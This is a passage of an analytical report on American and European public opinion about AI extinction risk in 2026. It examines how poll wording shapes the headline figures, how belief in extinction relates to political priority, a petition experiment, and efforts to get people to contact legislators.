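Executives' self-interest is a better reason to examine the remedies they propose than to doubt their warnings. An agreement to slow down could protect the companies already in the lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up "commercial advantage". China's *Global Times* similarly called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, which is a real burden. A listener can reasonably accept an executive's account of the danger and still want somebody else to design the rules.

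Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, also had something to promote. Its business depends on sharing models openly, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the incident by calling for broad access to AI for defenders. But that interest gave him no reason to invent the break-in, and OpenAI confirmed it despite having strong reason to deny it.

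## From belief to priority and action

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Far fewer called extinction likely, and hardly any ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Campaigners who treat this concern as a measure of public backing will therefore overestimate their support.

### American opinion in late 2026

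Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. On policy, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. The remaining 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

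Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put concern higher, with 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of weapons or terrorism, as in Reardon's argument, rather than a loss of control to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but that even more worried about misuse.

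Two other polls came closer to asking about disempowerment. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it, and 58% opposed building it. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked 2,545 adults about several risks. The Pulse of NH reports in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. The question about decisions concerns individuals depending on AI, not humanity losing its future, but the difference suggests that fewer people would initially disbelieve the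 gradual argument.

Politico asked the same questions in Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the US, saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Americans were unusually likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11% in the other five. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (2026) reported that a majority of adults in these countries wanted a pause, but its own figures range only from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK.

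### How the wording makes the headline

These polls could support the headline that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, or that only a quarter expect extinction. Much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they counted.

| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
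| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Politico, same question | | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% |
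| Politico, same question | | Almost certain | 17% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and call the risk "moderate", but probably wouldn't call extinction "likely". The same belief would count as alarm in the first two rows and as calm in the row for The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls. If Politico had counted only the top two of its answers, its headline figure would have been 37%, close to the figures from ABC News and The Argument, so the polls' underlying results differ less than their headlines.

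The verbs also matter, because something can "potentially threaten" human survival without being at all likely to end it. YouGov regularly asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that some people may answer according to how likely they think this is, and others according to how bad it would be. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so an answer of "concerned" doesn't show that someone thinks it likely.

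The table doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the polls also differed in date and method. The Argument surveyed registered voters before the break-ins became public, and ABC News used a panel recruited by random sampling. Only an experiment that asked random halves of one sample different questions could measure how much each difference in wording matters. But Politico's three figures range from 17% to 63% among the same people on the same days.

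Answers to questions about slowing AI down are just as sensitive to the options offered. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose the pause. Some of them may well have preferred a slowdown, which Politico didn't offer. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that most people wanted to slow development and very few wanted to stop it.

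A year earlier, a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Approving proposals one at a time is easier than choosing between them. The institute campaigns for such a policy, but this difference in format would explain much of the gap from Politico's 48% even with a neutral sponsor.

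The largest majorities favour measures milder than a worldwide halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. MIRI can't count all these people as supporters of a halt, because a law on safety testing would give most of them what they asked for.

### What has changed since 2023

Two polls can show a change in opinion only if they ask the same question in the same way. YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race repeatedly:

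| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first two figures come from YouGov's April poll of 20,810 adults and YouGov (2023), the third from MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov (2025). The fall during 2024 is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, even though the smaller sample had only 1,110 people. Yet by June 2025 concern had returned to its November 2023 level. That was a rise from December 2024 but a fall from April 2023, so campaigners and critics could each choose a starting date that supports their case.

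More general worry about AI followed a different course, rising modestly between 2023 and summer 2024 and then nearly levelling off. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a large survey called Pulse that asks how much people worry about AI's effects on their lives and society. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) compared about 5,600 answers from early 2025 with earlier ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey worries more than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, known as the probability of superiority. A value of 50% would mean no change. The result was 59% compared with April 2023, 57% compared with June 2023 and 51% compared with summer 2024.

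This measure compares two groups and doesn't track individuals, so Jamie E and Moss go too far when they describe it as 57–59% of adults worrying more than they would have in 2023. Even after the rise, 37% worried only a little and 19% not at all. While this general worry was higher than in 2023, YouGov's measure of concern about extinction was lower, so people were apparently becoming more uneasy about AI without becoming more afraid that it would kill everyone.

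The events of summer and autumn 2026 ought to have changed that, but the results from repeated poll questions are mixed. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In late September, after the break-ins and Coxon's warning, the figure was 53%. Those events evidently didn't make people more pessimistic about their own lives, though they could have raised fears for humanity, which this question doesn't cover.

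Concern about human extinction from AI appears to have risen on only one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Partisan shifts can also cancel out in an overall average. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved between late 2024 and August 2026, ending at 46%, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

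The parties are still closer on AI than on many subjects. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. The gap is wider on how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called them very serious. If people increasingly take their views on AI from their party, a campaigner who wins over one side may find the other harder to reach.

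### Believing in extinction without ranking it

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the clearest measurement of the gap between belief and priority. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

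| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could move the first figure by a few points either way, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made voters hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, and presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs or data centres.

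This result counts against ControlAI's theory that awareness leads to conviction and conviction leads to laws. A survey taken at one moment can't show what happens when someone changes their mind, so persuading people of the danger may still help. But a message that only made people think an AI catastrophe was more likely might barely change how high they rank AI among political issues.

The headline's "don't care" is unfair, however, because voters could choose only two issues, and someone who ranks AI third cares about it but isn't counted. When people can rate several goals separately, they rate human control of AI highly. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to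 prioritise protecting workers.

### Why people objected to the CAIS statement

An older study gives some idea of what people put ahead of AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the CAIS statement to 1,101 Americans and asked them why they agreed or disagreed. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed by reason, and one answer could contain several.

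| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more. | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction. | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet. | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control. | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits. | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings. | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction. | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that AI is not as serious as pandemics or nuclear war, and the statement itself may have prompted this by comparing them. Someone who says this could still think the risk deserves a great deal of attention. Others brought up climate change unprompted. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

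The people who said "not yet" often treated this as a complete argument. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down their text messages, an example that is now dated. Siri's limitations would justify waiting to act only if AI will improve slowly or people could solve the problem quickly once it appeared. An advocate could usefully address those assumptions.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons, and that answering an objection might not change their minds. It didn't weight the sample to match the population. The results are three years old, so they are more useful as a list of objections to prepare for than as a guide to how common each one is today.

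### Four explanations for the gap

Many answers to questions about extinction may be shallow. A respondent who has never thought about the subject can quickly tick "likely" and forget about it, which would explain why the answer has so little connection with how they rank issues. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, close to the 43% who in June 2025 were concerned about AI doing so. Respondents may have thought of AI anyway, or many may have been expressing a general unease that has little to do with AI. Researchers could find out by asking people who call extinction likely how they think it would happen, then asking again a month later.

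Another plausible explanation is that voters think the danger is far off. "Likely" doesn't specify a date, so a voter could expect AI to end humanity in 200 years and sensibly worry more about this year's rent. The pollsters at The Argument think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They note that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. They also compare AI with abortion, where opinion shifted sharply against Republicans only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

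If this is right, a visible disaster could quickly move AI up voters' list of priorities. The Hugging Face incident doesn't seem to have been enough. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted just before the November elections that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. But the incident harmed a company that most people had never heard of, so it was a weak test of this idea.

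There is less evidence that people rank AI low as a political priority because they feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke about the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected companies to develop superhuman AI, whether or not they liked the idea. A person who considers something inevitable has little reason to make it a political priority. But large majorities support safety standards, which suggests that people think governments could do something useful. They may doubt their own influence more than they doubt that standards would work. That would explain their inaction better than it explains the low priority they give AI.

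Competition from other problems must explain part of the gap, because a list of two problems leaves out nearly all the others. Even among possible causes of human extinction, at least four concerned more people than AI did in YouGov's April 2023 polling. But competition can't explain the whole gap, because somebody who seriously expected AI to kill their children within ten years would hardly rank it below taxes. People who rank other problems higher must see the danger from AI as distant, unlikely or beyond anyone's control, or must not have thought about it much.

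The evidence best fits a combination of competition, distance and shallow answers, but nobody has separated their effects. A survey could at least test the distance explanation by asking voters who think extinction is likely when they expect it, then checking whether their answers predict how they rank AI.

### Petitions

A large experiment measured how many people act on their opinions about AI, though it covered AI's economic effects and not extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, following a preregistered plan. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to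 protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. At the end of the survey, those who had agreed could follow a link to sign.

| Statement | Effect on wanting politicians to intervene (points) | Effect on willingness to sign any petition (points) |
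|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement clearly increased demand for government action, but the study found no sign that it made people more willing to act themselves. The study could have missed a small effect, since one under about 2.5 points would not have been statistically significant. The balanced statement moved the two outcomes in opposite directions. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which holds for two of the statements but not for the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning.

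The drop from intention to action was much larger than any of these effects. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, although signing took just a few clicks. The researchers had also added around 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that nobody would feel exposed by signing.

Some of the drop may come from the study's design. The polling company didn't allow a link when people agreed to sign, so participants had to wait until the end and then go to another website. In studies by Social Change Lab and by Hackenburg and colleagues, much larger shares of participants signed real petitions. Small obstacles, the topic and how the request is made could all contribute to the difference. The easiest improvement for a campaigner may be to put the link right next to the request.

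The researchers also couldn't match signatures to what people had read, so we can't tell from the 3% which statement worked best in practice. They calculate that the same rate across the population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that is very optimistic, since somebody would have to give every American the same survey and a link. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no lasting effect of the statements on policy preferences.

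### Votes, money and messages to legislators

Evidence that fear of AI disempowerment changes how people vote is hard to find. Worried voters may have no obvious way to express that fear in their vote. In the ABC News poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. Concern on both sides of politics can help a bill pass, but it gives voters little reason to switch parties.

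The money in the 2026 elections is weak evidence too, because most of it came from people with a stake in the outcome. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks of AI political action committees spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending then went to contested general elections. The Intercept says they held back once they saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. If so, public opinion changed the behaviour of a powerful industry without AI being a top issue for many voters. But that opinion seems to have been at least as much about electricity bills and local building projects as about superintelligence.

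Contacting a legislator is a better measure of concern about the risk itself, but few people do it. About 30,000 people have written to lawmakers through ControlAI, or roughly one in 10,000 adults in Britain and the United States. More than half the public in those countries sees at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Still, even a few letters can matter to a politician who rarely receives any on the subject.
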